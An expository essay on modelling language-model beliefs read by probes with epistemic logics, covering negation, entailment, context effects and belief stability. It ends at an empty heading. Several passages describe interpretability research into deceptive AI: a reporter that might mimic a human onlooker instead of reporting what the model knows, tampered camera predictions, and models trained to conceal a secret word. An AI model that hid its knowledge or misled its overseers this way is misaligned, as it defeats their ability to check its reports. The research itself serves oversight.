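# Possible Worlds, Belief Bases and Awareness Logics as Models of Probe-Derived Beliefs

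## From probe outputs to a table of believed sentences

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Logicians write "the agent believes that φ" as the formula Bφ and work out what follows from it. The subject took its modern form in 1962, when the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds. On his account, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out.

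Logics of belief can now be applied to large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind current chatbots. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, that take in numbers from inside such a model and label each sentence according to whether the model treats it as true. The sentences with a positive label are naturally called the model's beliefs. Logicians have several incompatible accounts of what a body of belief is. In Saul Kripke's models, it is a set of worlds that the agent considers possible. Kurt Konolige's deduction model replaces the worlds with stored sentences and a limited set of inference rules, while Emiliano Lorini's belief bases start from stored sentences and compute the worlds from them. The awareness logic of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern keeps the worlds and filters out sentences that the agent cannot entertain. Deciding which account fits a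 list of probe labels requires knowing how the list is produced.

### What a probe measures

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts these vectors and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a probe is a separate model that takes an activation as input and has no access to the text behind it. They compare the task to inferring, from a brain scan alone, whether someone contemplating a claim believes it.

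The technique is older than its use on language. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks; Azaria and Mitchell applied it to truth in 2023. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements that people have already labelled true or false, records an activation for each, usually at the last token, and fits a classifier that predicts the label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gives the common logistic form:

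P(True | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w a vector of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score rises the further an activation lies along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe, each trained on 80 per cent of the statements and tested on the rest. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and results were best in the middle layers. Such probes can do well on simple material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

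A threshold converts the score into a yes or no. If w·x + b is 1.2 for some sentence, the score is about 0.77, which gives a yes at a threshold of 0.5 and a no at 0.9. The researcher's choice of threshold therefore affects how many beliefs the model appears to have.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue against treating 0.77 as the model's degree of belief. Mapping a raw score to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a calibrated probability, and a score of 0.5 may come from an uncertain model or from a probe that cannot tell the cases apart. They also point out that the probe's training labels record what people take to be true. People can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but they do not know how the model classes that sentence, or whether its training data ever mentioned Bissau.

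Some critics go further and deny that a language model can believe anything, since it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was trained to optimise does not settle how it works. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains, some of the time. They leave open whether models have beliefs, but propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Logic bears most directly on coherence. We can test a list of probe verdicts for coherence without settling whether models have beliefs, as long as "believed" means only that the probe returned a yes.

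### Reporters

A latent-knowledge reporter takes a question as input, whereas a probe answers only the question fixed by its training labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) proposed the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predicted picture may show nothing wrong, even though the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture. The proposal is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which shares its internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

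People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two very different reporters give the same answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This matters for anyone who wants to derive a logic of belief from a reporter's answers, because a human simulator would produce an orderly list of the beliefs of an imagined onlooker rather than those of the predictor.

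Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built working reporters in *Activation Oracles*. They trained language models to answer plain-English questions, such as "Is this statement true?", about another model's activations, which are inserted into the prompt. The training set held about a million examples, including yes/no classification tasks and the prediction of neighbouring text. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle gave the correct word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Because it still missed the word in about four cases out of five, an oracle's failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent.

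The results from any of these instruments can be put in a report table, which is a finite list of formulas, each marked yes (reported as believed) or no (not reported as believed). The formulas marked yes make up the belief set.

### From English to formulas

Probes and reporters work on English sentences, or on the activations they cause, but logics work on formulas, so the sentences have to be translated into formulas. The usual method starts with atomic sentences (p, q, r and so on), which the logic treats as having no internal structure, and builds the rest with connectives: ¬ for "it is not the case that", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then".

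Suppose a model is helping a company move its database to a new system. Let p stand for "the database has been backed up", q for "the migration is safe to run" and r for "the restore was tested", meaning that someone checked whether the data can be recovered from the backup. Treating all three as atoms discards information about how they are related. One can hardly test a restore without a backup, so r seems to imply p, but believing both r and ¬p is consistent in any logic unless the analyst adds r→p.

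How to represent negation is a more consequential decision. The sentence "the database has not been backed up" has its own activation, and nothing in the classifier ties its score to the score for p. An analyst who doubts that the two scores are linked could give the sentence its own atom, s, instead of writing it as ¬p. A model that accepted both sentences would then believe p and s, which do not contradict each other. Writing ¬p commits the analyst to treating the sentences as logical opposites, and experiments on how probes handle negation bear on whether that is justified.

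The conditional is less troublesome. In logic, p→q is true whenever p is false or q is true, whereas someone who says "if the database has been backed up, the migration is safe to run" normally means that there is some connection between the backup and the migration's safety. On either reading, q follows from p and the conditional.

### Three ways to read a "no"

If the instrument returns a no for q, the model may disbelieve q, taking the migration to be unsafe. It may have considered q without forming an opinion. Or it may be unable to entertain q at all, for example because nothing in its training gave it the concept of a database migration.

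Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put part of this into a definition. A sentence φ counts as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge assigns φ a probability at or above a threshold, as false if it assigns ¬φ a probability at or above a threshold, and as neither if both fall short. They created sentences of the third kind by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these sentences as true or false. But the "neither" category covers both sentences about things a model has no information about and contested claims, on which it may have plenty of information but no settled view.

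A "no" in a report table means only that the instrument did not report the sentence as believed. Asking about ¬q as well helps identify disbelief, since a model that disbelieves q should get a "yes" for ¬q. If both q and ¬q get a "no", the model may have no opinion on q or may be unable to entertain the subject at all. The sentence "either the migration is safe to run or it is not" may help to distinguish these two cases, because an agent without an opinion can accept it, while an agent that cannot entertain the subject cannot. A "no" can also result from a fault in the instrument. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training on the activations of secret-keeping models can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

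### Belief as sentences and belief as worlds

A belief set is a set of sentences, and one could model an agent's beliefs with that alone. The agent would believe every sentence in the set, and the set could contain any combination of sentences. The possible-worlds model, which has dominated epistemic logic, starts instead from ways things could be.

A Kripke structure consists of a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which atomic sentences are true at each world, and a relation R that links each world to the worlds an agent there considers possible, its accessible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates it with Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it. With two atoms, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", there are four worlds. Zoe hears clucking, which excludes the two without a hen. The dog never barks, so she cannot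 exclude either of the others. The Encyclopedia uses the example for knowledge, and belief works the same way with its own relation:

Bφ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

Both worlds left to Zoe contain a hen, so she believes that there is a hen. Only one contains a dog, so she believes neither that there is a dog nor that there is none.

Under this definition, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, a property called closure. Suppose an agent believes p and p→q. Then both are true at every accessible world, so q is true at every accessible world too, and the agent believes q. The same reasoning works for any premises and any conclusion that follows from them, however long the proof. The agent also believes every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all worlds. Logicians call this combination logical omniscience, and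 no finite reasoner has it. Hintikka himself noted that a person who knows p may fail to see that q follows from it.

Closure also appears in definitions of belief for language models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes belief, which requires only high confidence in p relative to the alternatives, from a stricter state called belief⁺. To believe⁺ p, a model must believe p and everything p implies, and must believe nothing that implies ¬p. Read literally, this is weaker than closure in a Kripke structure, because it draws consequences from one sentence at a time. A model could believe⁺ p and believe⁺ p→q without believing q, which follows only from the two together.

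Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, wanted an account suited to knowledge-representation systems, which are programs that store facts and reason from them. He separated two notions that the possible-worlds approach does not distinguish. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it actually holds that sentence, and implicitly believes whatever follows from its explicit beliefs, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. Omniscience is not a problem for implicit belief, which concerns only what the world would be like if the agent's explicit beliefs were true.

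A probe's construction does not determine whether a yes records implicit or explicit belief. Suppose the probe returns yes for p, yes for p→q and no for q. If it tracks implicit belief, at least one of these verdicts must be wrong. If it tracks explicit belief, all three could be correct, because the model may not have inferred q from the other two.

### The three tables

Three small tables are enough to distinguish the logics. A dash means that nobody ran the probe on that sentence, which is different from a "no".

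| Formula | English sentence | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | The database has been backed up. | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬p | The database has not been backed up. | – | – | yes |
| q | The migration is safe to run. | no | no | no |
| ¬q | The migration is not safe to run. | no | no | – |
| r | The restore was tested. | no | – | – |
| ¬r | The restore was not tested. | no | – | – |
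| p→q | If the database has been backed up, the migration is safe to run. | – | yes | – |

Table A shows one belief and two gaps. None of the sentences marked "no" follows from p, so closure raises no difficulty. The table doesn't show whether the model has no opinion about the restore or has no concept of a restore.

In Table B, the model accepts that there is a backup and that a backup makes the migration safe, but the table has a "no" for "the migration is safe", where closure requires a "yes".

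Table C contains a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. From p we can infer "p or q", and from that and ¬p we can infer q. Closure would therefore add q to the belief set, but the table's entry for q is "no".

The threshold can exclude some of these tables before any logic is applied. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that existing probes implicitly assume that the probability of ¬φ is one minus the probability of φ. If a probe's scores did follow this rule, a threshold above 0.5 could never give a yes to both p and ¬p, so Table C could not occur. With a threshold of 0.5 or below, q and ¬q could never both get a no, so Tables A and B could not occur. Real probes score each sentence from its own activation, so the scores for a sentence and its negation need not add up to one.

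Each table then tests whether each logic can represent its verdicts, and what must be given up or explained to do so. A logic can accommodate Table B without closure, but then it needs an account of which inferences the agent does draw. It can keep closure if one of the verdicts is treated as a mistake. Or it can apply closure only to implicit belief, with an explanation of what keeps q from being explicit.

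## What probes report about negations, paraphrases and unfamiliar sentences

Tables A, B and C are invented, and experiments are needed to show whether real probes produce such patterns. There are several studies of negation, a little work on "and" and "or", and almost nothing on whether the sentences a probe marks as believed are closed under entailment.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that help to sort this evidence. Accuracy means that the verdicts are mostly right on questions that people can settle and that the model ought to get right. Coherence covers consistency and what they call richness, so a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Uniformity requires one way of decoding truth in every domain, so a representation would fail if the direction that marks truth for cities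 marked falsehood for numbers. Use means that the model uses the representation to compute its output.

Coherent reports are weak evidence that a probe has found beliefs, because the sentences true at any possible world also form a consistent set that contains all its own consequences. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world w" among the properties a probe could pick up instead of belief, alongside "believed by most Westerners". Incoherent reports are harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the model or with the probe, and research on negation has largely tried to determine which.

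### A sentence and its negation

The early truth probes did badly on negation. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained claims such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". Before proposing their four requirements, Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B and added negations. On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layers and the training method. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

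Burns and colleagues had tried to build consistency into the probe itself. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, needs no truth labels. It takes pairs made up of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and looks for a probe p that minimises a loss, which Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give as the average over all pairs of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

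The first term is zero when the scores for a sentence and its negation add up to one. The second prevents the probe from achieving this by scoring everything at 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile as well. They attribute this to how easy coherence is to achieve, since too many properties other than belief give a sentence and its negation opposite values.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis, arguing that the inconsistency lies in the language models and that simple probes work once a model represents truth clearly enough. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested them on the negations of those sentences. The eight models ranged from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The probes failed on all six topics with the two smallest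 models. They succeeded on four topics with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. In a control experiment with sentences about animals, probes did little better than chance on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights but separated true from false perfectly on the trained model, which supports the claim that trained models contain something for a probe to find.

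Bao and colleagues set a low bar for "success", counting any AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and even a perfect AUROC of 1 does not guarantee consistent answers. Suppose a probe gives true affirmative sentences 0.9 and false ones 0.7, and gives true negated sentences 0.8 and false ones 0.6. The AUROC is 1 within each group. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies every sentence and its negation as true, which is the pattern throughout Table C. At a threshold of 0.75, the same scores produce no contradictions. The trend with model size is therefore good evidence that the ranking of negated sentences improves, but it does not show how often a probe classifies both p and ¬p as true.

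A researcher can also measure disbelief in p without using a negated sentence, by training a second probe to detect falsehood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did so for sixteen open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. If falsehood were just the absence of truth, the two probes' directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. The directions were less opposed than that, and least opposed for the probes that transferred best between subjects. They conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Part of the effect may come from the design, because each probe also had to exclude sentences that are neither true nor false, which can pull both directions off a shared axis. A yes from a falsehood probe on "the database has been backed up" is still a different measurement from a yes from a truth probe on "the database has not been backed up", and the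 two may disagree. The row for ¬p in the report tables records the truth probe's result on the negated sentence.

Some scoring rules remove contradictions before anyone can count them. Schouten and colleagues combine the scores for a sentence and its negation into one:

score(x) = ½ [1 − p(x⁻) + p(x⁺)]

The combined scores for a sentence and its negation always add up to one, which rules out Table C at any threshold above 0.5. For example, raw scores of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.55 and 0.45. This rule suits the paper's focus on context, but because of it, the results cannot show whether a probe's raw scores for a sentence and its negation both exceed the threshold.

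### Conjunction and disjunction

Bao and colleagues also trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single claims and tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe did better than chance on every topic, but they did noticeably worse with "or" than with "and" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish–English translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

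In a Kripke structure, an agent believes p∧q exactly when it believes p and believes q, because both must hold at every accessible world. One could check whether a probe follows this rule by counting how often it labels a conjunction true but one of its parts false. Bao and colleagues report only how probes rank true compound sentences against false ones, so this count is unknown.

Disjunction works differently, since an agent can believe p∨q without believing either part, as Zoe does with "there is a dog in the yard or there is not". The test sentences barely test such cases, because they joined claims whose truth is known and which were already in the probes' training data. Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd", would test one. Nobody knows which it is, but a coherent believer accepts the disjunction, and a researcher can check for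 this without knowing the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately used only simple statements relating two things, so their data can't be used to test this.

### Paraphrase

Herrmann and Levinstein's definition of coherence also requires the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning. Swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change the verdict. Replacing "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" should not change it either, even though no rule of propositional logic connects those two sentences.

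None of the studies covered here scored sentences alongside their paraphrases and counted the disagreements. The nearest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who applied probes trained on plain statements to pairs of questions and answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B produced twenty answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55 per cent of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80 per cent of them, and 64 per cent of those it accepted were correct. So the probe's training on statements carries over to answers to some extent. We can learn little about paraphrase from this result, though, because the study did not compare the probe's verdict on an answer with its verdict on a statement of the same fact.

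Paraphrases cause problems earlier than contradictions do. Some logics can represent a yes for both p and ¬p. But two wordings of one claim normally become the same formula. If a probe accepts "the database has been backed up" and rejects "a backup of the database exists", the row for p would need both a yes and a no, so there would be no report table for any logic to fit. The analyst could choose one wording in advance or average the scores over several. Giving each wording its own atom would also produce a table, but it would treat two ways of saying one thing as two beliefs.

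### Entailment between sentences

A direct test of closure would take sentences that a probe marks as believed, find others that follow from them, and count how often the probe gives those a no. For Table B, this would mean checking q in the cases with a yes for both p and p→q. None of the studies covered here does this.

Schouten and colleagues come closest, using pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. Some pairs come from SNLI, a collection of statements about pictures, in which "Four children are playing in some water" entails "The children are wet". Others come from EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions. Each prompt labels first the premise and then the hypothesis as correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the model's activations at the second label. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B, with and without instruction tuning. The figures below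 are average scores for the hypothesis from logistic regression probes trained on prompts that included premises, at the smaller Llama's most accurate layer.

| Dataset | Premise's relation to hypothesis | No premise (all pairs) | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | entails | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| EntailmentBank | contradicts | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | entails | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
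| SNLI | contradicts | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

When the premise is affirmed, the scores move a long way in the right direction. Schouten and colleagues tested whether the position of one sentence along the truth direction affects the position of another by altering the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama in layers 8 to 14. They pushed the representation of an affirmed premise towards falsehood without changing the text. Scores for entailed hypotheses fell by about ten percentage points at most, and scores for contradicted ones rose. This is some evidence for the requirement of use, because the model's later processing depends on the feature that the probe reads. The effect is modest, though, since a score that dropped ten points from 0.92 would still count as a yes at most thresholds.

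These results do not establish closure, for two reasons. First, they are averages, which hide individual pairs in which the premise gets a yes and the hypothesis a no. Second, the prompt includes the premise just before the hypothesis, whereas each row of Table B comes from a sentence presented alone. A model could link two sentences when they appear together and still give the second a low score when it appears by itself. Behavioural tests address the separate question of whether models draw such inferences when asked.

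### Dependence on preceding context

The last column of the table is less reassuring. If the prompt says that a supporting premise is incorrect, the hypothesis should score no higher than it does with no premise at all. On EntailmentBank it scored somewhat higher, 0.60 against 0.50. On SNLI it scored 0.81, almost as high as when the prompt called the premise correct, so the word "incorrect" seems to have had little effect on the probe's output there. Schouten and colleagues note that a model might ignore what the prompt asserts and rely on its own assessment of the premise. That might explain the result on EntailmentBank, whose science questions have general facts as premises that a model could have learned. It explains the SNLI result poorly, because those premises describe pictures the model has never seen.

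Irrelevant text also changed the scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced premises with unrelated sentences or random characters and expressed the resulting change as a multiple of the real premise's effect. For the logistic regression probe trained without premises, again on EntailmentBank and in its most accurate layer, this multiple was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training on prompts with premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58.

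Bao and colleagues found more stability in a test that put five worked examples before a multiple-choice question. The probes performed almost equally well whether all five examples had correct answers or three had wrong ones. The two results are compatible because they measured how well the probes ranked answers overall, and individual scores can shift a good deal without changing the overall ranking quality. Instruction tuning may also matter. In its later layers, the tuned version of OLMo responded more strongly than the untuned one to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise.

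A probe's yes for q is therefore relative to the text before q, which may be empty. If an analyst fills one row of a report table by probing a sentence on its own and another by probing a sentence in the middle of a conversation, the two rows may not describe the same beliefs. An apparent failure of closure may then reflect only the change of context.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

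Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with three possible answers, called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), to handle sentences such as the one about the invented city of Staakess. Probes usually read only the last token, but sAwMIL also reads earlier ones. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" does not become true or false until "Latvia" appears, and the researchers saw no reason to assume that the model carries the signal unchanged to the full stop.

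The method therefore treats a sentence as a bag of token activations, some of which may carry the signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three categories of sentence: true, false and neither. For each category, a first classifier learns to separate its bags from the rest, which identifies the tokens that matter most. The method then labels the highest-scoring tokens positive if they belong to the part of the sentence that settles its truth, and labels all other tokens negative. A second classifier is trained on these labels. The outputs for the three categories are then converted into probabilities that add up to one.

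They then applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn scores into sets of labels. One label in the set means a confident verdict, several labels mean uncertainty, and an empty set means the sentence is unlike any of the examples. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. Since people supplied the labels, the guarantee does not cover what the model takes to be true.

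The tests used about 22,700 statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, including simple negations with "not". For the older two-way probes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a sentence as "neither" whenever conformal prediction did not return exactly one label. These probes still often misclassified the invented sentences. sAwMIL classified all three kinds better, and it held up better on subjects outside its training data. Shifting a model's activations along sAwMIL's truth direction just before the final words of a statement changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44, against 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe. Another two-way probe, from Bürger and colleagues, reached 0.41, but its classifications transferred poorly.

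A verdict of "neither" matches the pattern for q and r in Table A and Zoe's uncertainty about the dog in a Kripke structure. But all the "neither" sentences contain made-up names, so the third category could partly reflect how strange the words are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that such sentences stand in for missing knowledge and need further validation.

### Retraining the probe on the same activations

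In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues, including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, use sAwMIL to study how stable a model's beliefs are. They test sixteen open models of similar size on the same three domains. They add sentences from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", to the invented sentences, which they call synthetic. Neither kind is true of the real world, but the fictional names probably appeared in a model's training data, and the synthetic ones cannot have. A third group, called noise, consists of random vectors with the same statistical profile as real activations.

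Their definition of a belief set starts from a decision procedure g, which labels a sentence s as True or Not True. Its verdict depends on Θ, a choice of which "neither" sentences to count as true:

B(Θ) = { s : s is in fact true, and g(s, Θ) = True }

In the baseline, Θ₀, none of them counts as true. The retractions are the sentences that belong to B(Θ₀) but not to B(Θ).

For the probing version, Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true sentences from everything else. They then relabelled one group, such as the synthetic sentences, as "true" and trained a second probe on the same activations. They ran both probes on the same held-out true sentences. In the prompting version, they asked the model whether each statement was true, false or neither. The baseline prompt contained only this question, while the other prompts put a hundred sentences from the relevant group before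 it. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all true test sentences, pooled over the sixteen models.

| Method | Group treated as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Synthetic | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| Probing | Fictional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Probing | Fictional, true within the story | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Probing | Noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
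| Prompting | Synthetic | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompting | Fictional | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| Prompting | Fictional, true within the story | 24.5 | 25.4 | 18.6 |

Synthetic sentences caused the most retractions in every domain and with both methods. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends on familiarity, and that a model's truth judgements are most fragile when unfamiliar material counts as true. The percentages understate the losses because they include sentences outside the baseline belief set, which cannot leave it. If we count only sentences in the baseline set, the loss rises from 32.7 to 47 per cent for word definitions and from 36.3 to 59 per cent for cities under prompting. The largest loss on that measure is 66 per cent, for medical treatments under prompting.

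It is less clear that the probing figures describe the model's beliefs. Between the probe's two rounds of training, the model received no new text and its activations stayed the same. Only the labels changed, which moved the line the probe draws between classes. Dies and colleagues relate their work to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a rational agent's beliefs survive small, justified changes in the evidence, but in the probing condition the model receives no evidence. The new labels also do not form a coherent hypothesis about the world, because the synthetic and fictional groups contain both affirmative and negated sentences. A probe can therefore learn to count both "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" and its negation as true.

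A simpler explanation is geometric. Dies and colleagues found that, in most of the models, the activations for synthetic sentences lie close to those for real true and false sentences, while the fictional ones form a more distant cluster. Relabelling points in the middle of the factual sentences forces the classifier to redraw its line through them, but relabelling a distant cluster need not move the line much. On city locations, random noise also caused almost as many retractions as synthetic sentences did (183 against 213, out of 10,000 verdicts), even though noise has no meaning that a model could be familiar with.

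The ranking also changes with the probe. When Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Mean Difference probe, whose truth direction runs from the average false activation to the average true one, fictional sentences caused the most retractions in all three domains, and word definitions became the domain with the fewest. They attribute this to the probe, because a distant cluster can easily shift its averages. They may well be right that sAwMIL is the better instrument, and the prompting results agree with its ranking. But the prompting baseline had no preamble and there was no noise condition, so some of the retractions may come simply from putting a hundred odd sentences before a question.

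B(Θ) also differs from the belief sets in Tables A to C because it contains only true sentences, so it can never include both a sentence and its negation. A probe that classified every sentence as true would have a consistent B(Θ) and would never retract anything. To test a logic of belief, one would also have to keep the false sentences that the probe accepts, and record which probe produced the table and what labels it was trained on. Two probes trained on the same activations can return different belief sets, and a logic that fits one may not fit the other.

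## When a Kripke structure fits a finite set of reports

A Kripke structure fits a report table if it contains a world at which the agent believes every formula marked yes and none marked no. We can check mechanically whether such a structure exists, whichever probe produced the table. For one agent and formulas that do not mention belief, the check requires only propositional logic.

KD45 is a standard logic of belief named after its axioms. K is closure under implication, and D rules out believing a contradiction. Axioms 4 and 5 give the agent correct beliefs about which propositions it believes and which it does not. The accessible worlds in a Kripke structure can generally vary from world to world, but Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that a single KD45 agent can always be modelled with one real world and one non-empty set of accessible worlds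 that is the same from every world. The real world may lie outside that set, in which case some of the agent's beliefs can be false.

### The test and its proof

Let Y be the set of yes formulas and N the set of no formulas. A KD45 structure fits the table if and only if

1. Y is consistent, meaning that some valuation makes every formula in Y true, and
2. Y entails no formula in N.

Suppose first that a structure fits. The agent considers at least one world possible, and every formula in Y is true there, so Y is consistent. Let ψ be any no formula. The agent does not believe ψ, so ψ is false at some accessible world. Every formula in Y is true at that world, so Y does not entail ψ.

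For the other direction, suppose both conditions hold. For each no formula ψ, condition 2 guarantees a valuation that makes all of Y true and ψ false, and we create a world with that valuation. If the table has no such formulas, we create a single world from the valuation in condition 1. Let the agent consider all these worlds possible, and choose any of them as the real world. Every yes formula is true at all these worlds, so the agent believes it. Every no formula is false at the world created for it, so the agent does not believe it.

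Condition 1 matters only for tables without any "no" entries. An inconsistent set entails every formula, so if even one formula is marked "no", condition 2 already excludes an inconsistent Y.

The second half of the proof also gives a procedure, which checks for each no formula ψ whether the formulas in Y and ¬ψ can all be true together. A table with a hundred no formulas requires a hundred of these satisfiability checks and at most a hundred worlds. A single check can take a long time, since a truth table for twenty atoms has more than a million rows and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete. Fagin and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete when one KD45 or S5 agent is added to the language. Their proof similarly keeps one world as a witness for each belief the agent lacks and discards the rest. With two or more agents the problem becomes PSPACE-complete,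 which most researchers expect to be harder.

An alternative is to make every valuation that satisfies Y an accessible world. Fagin and colleagues call this the maximal model. It fits the reports whenever any structure does, and the agent believes only what follows from the yes formulas. However, the number of worlds can double with each additional atom.

### Tables A, B and C

The construction gives these results for the three tables.

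| Table | No formula | What its world must make true | World found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | q | p, ¬q | w₁: p true, q and r false |
| A | ¬q | p, q | w₂: p, q and r true |
| A | r | p, ¬r | w₁ |
| A | ¬r | p, r | w₂ |
| B | q | p, p→q, ¬q | none |
| B | ¬q | p, p→q, q | p and q true |
| C | q | p, ¬p, ¬q | none |

Table A passes, and two worlds are enough to account for its four "no" formulas. In w₁ the backup exists, but the migration is unsafe and nobody has tested the restore. In w₂ the backup exists, the restore has been tested and the migration is safe. An agent with only these two worlds also believes that the migration is safe if and only if the restore was tested, which nobody probed. Adding worlds for the other two valuations in which the backup exists removes this belief and changes nothing in the table, so more than one structure fits.

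Passing the test does not show that the model has the concept of a restore. In the structure, the agent believes every logical truth, including r∨¬r, so Table A would fail the test if a researcher probed that sentence and got a no.

Table B fails only on the row for q. Its yes formulas are consistent, since a world where p and q are both true satisfies them, but no world makes p and p→q true and q false. In Table C, no world satisfies all the yes formulas, even if we ignore q.

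### What K45 and S5 change

K45 is KD45 without axiom D. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella describe a one-agent structure as a set of worlds W, a subset W′ that the agent considers possible, and a valuation for each world. KD45 requires W′ to contain at least one world, whereas K45 allows it to be empty.

An empty W′ does not fit Table C. The agent believes whatever is true at every world in W′, so if W′ is empty, the agent trivially believes every formula. That includes p and ¬p, as the table requires, but also q, for which the table has a no. An agent with no accessible worlds can match only a table that consists entirely of yeses. For K45, then, condition 2 is the only condition a table must meet. A table with a yes for p, a yes for ¬p and no other rows would pass under K45 and fail under KD45.

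S5 is stricter than KD45 because it sets W′ equal to W, so the real world is always among those the agent considers possible and everything the agent believes is true. Exactly the same tables fit both logics, because the construction could choose the real world from among the accessible ones. The two differ only when the analyst adds facts about the actual world. If the company's engineers discover that the database was never backed up, Table A still fits KD45 as a record of a false belief, but it no longer fits S5. Probes do mark some false sentences as believed, so S5 suits a table only after someone has removed them, as Dies and colleagues did when they restricted their belief sets to true sentences.

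The introspection axioms do not affect these results, because no formula in the tables mentions belief and the first half of the proof used only the existence of an accessible world. Testing introspection would require more rows, with sentences such as "the model believes that the database has been backed up".

### The content of a belief state

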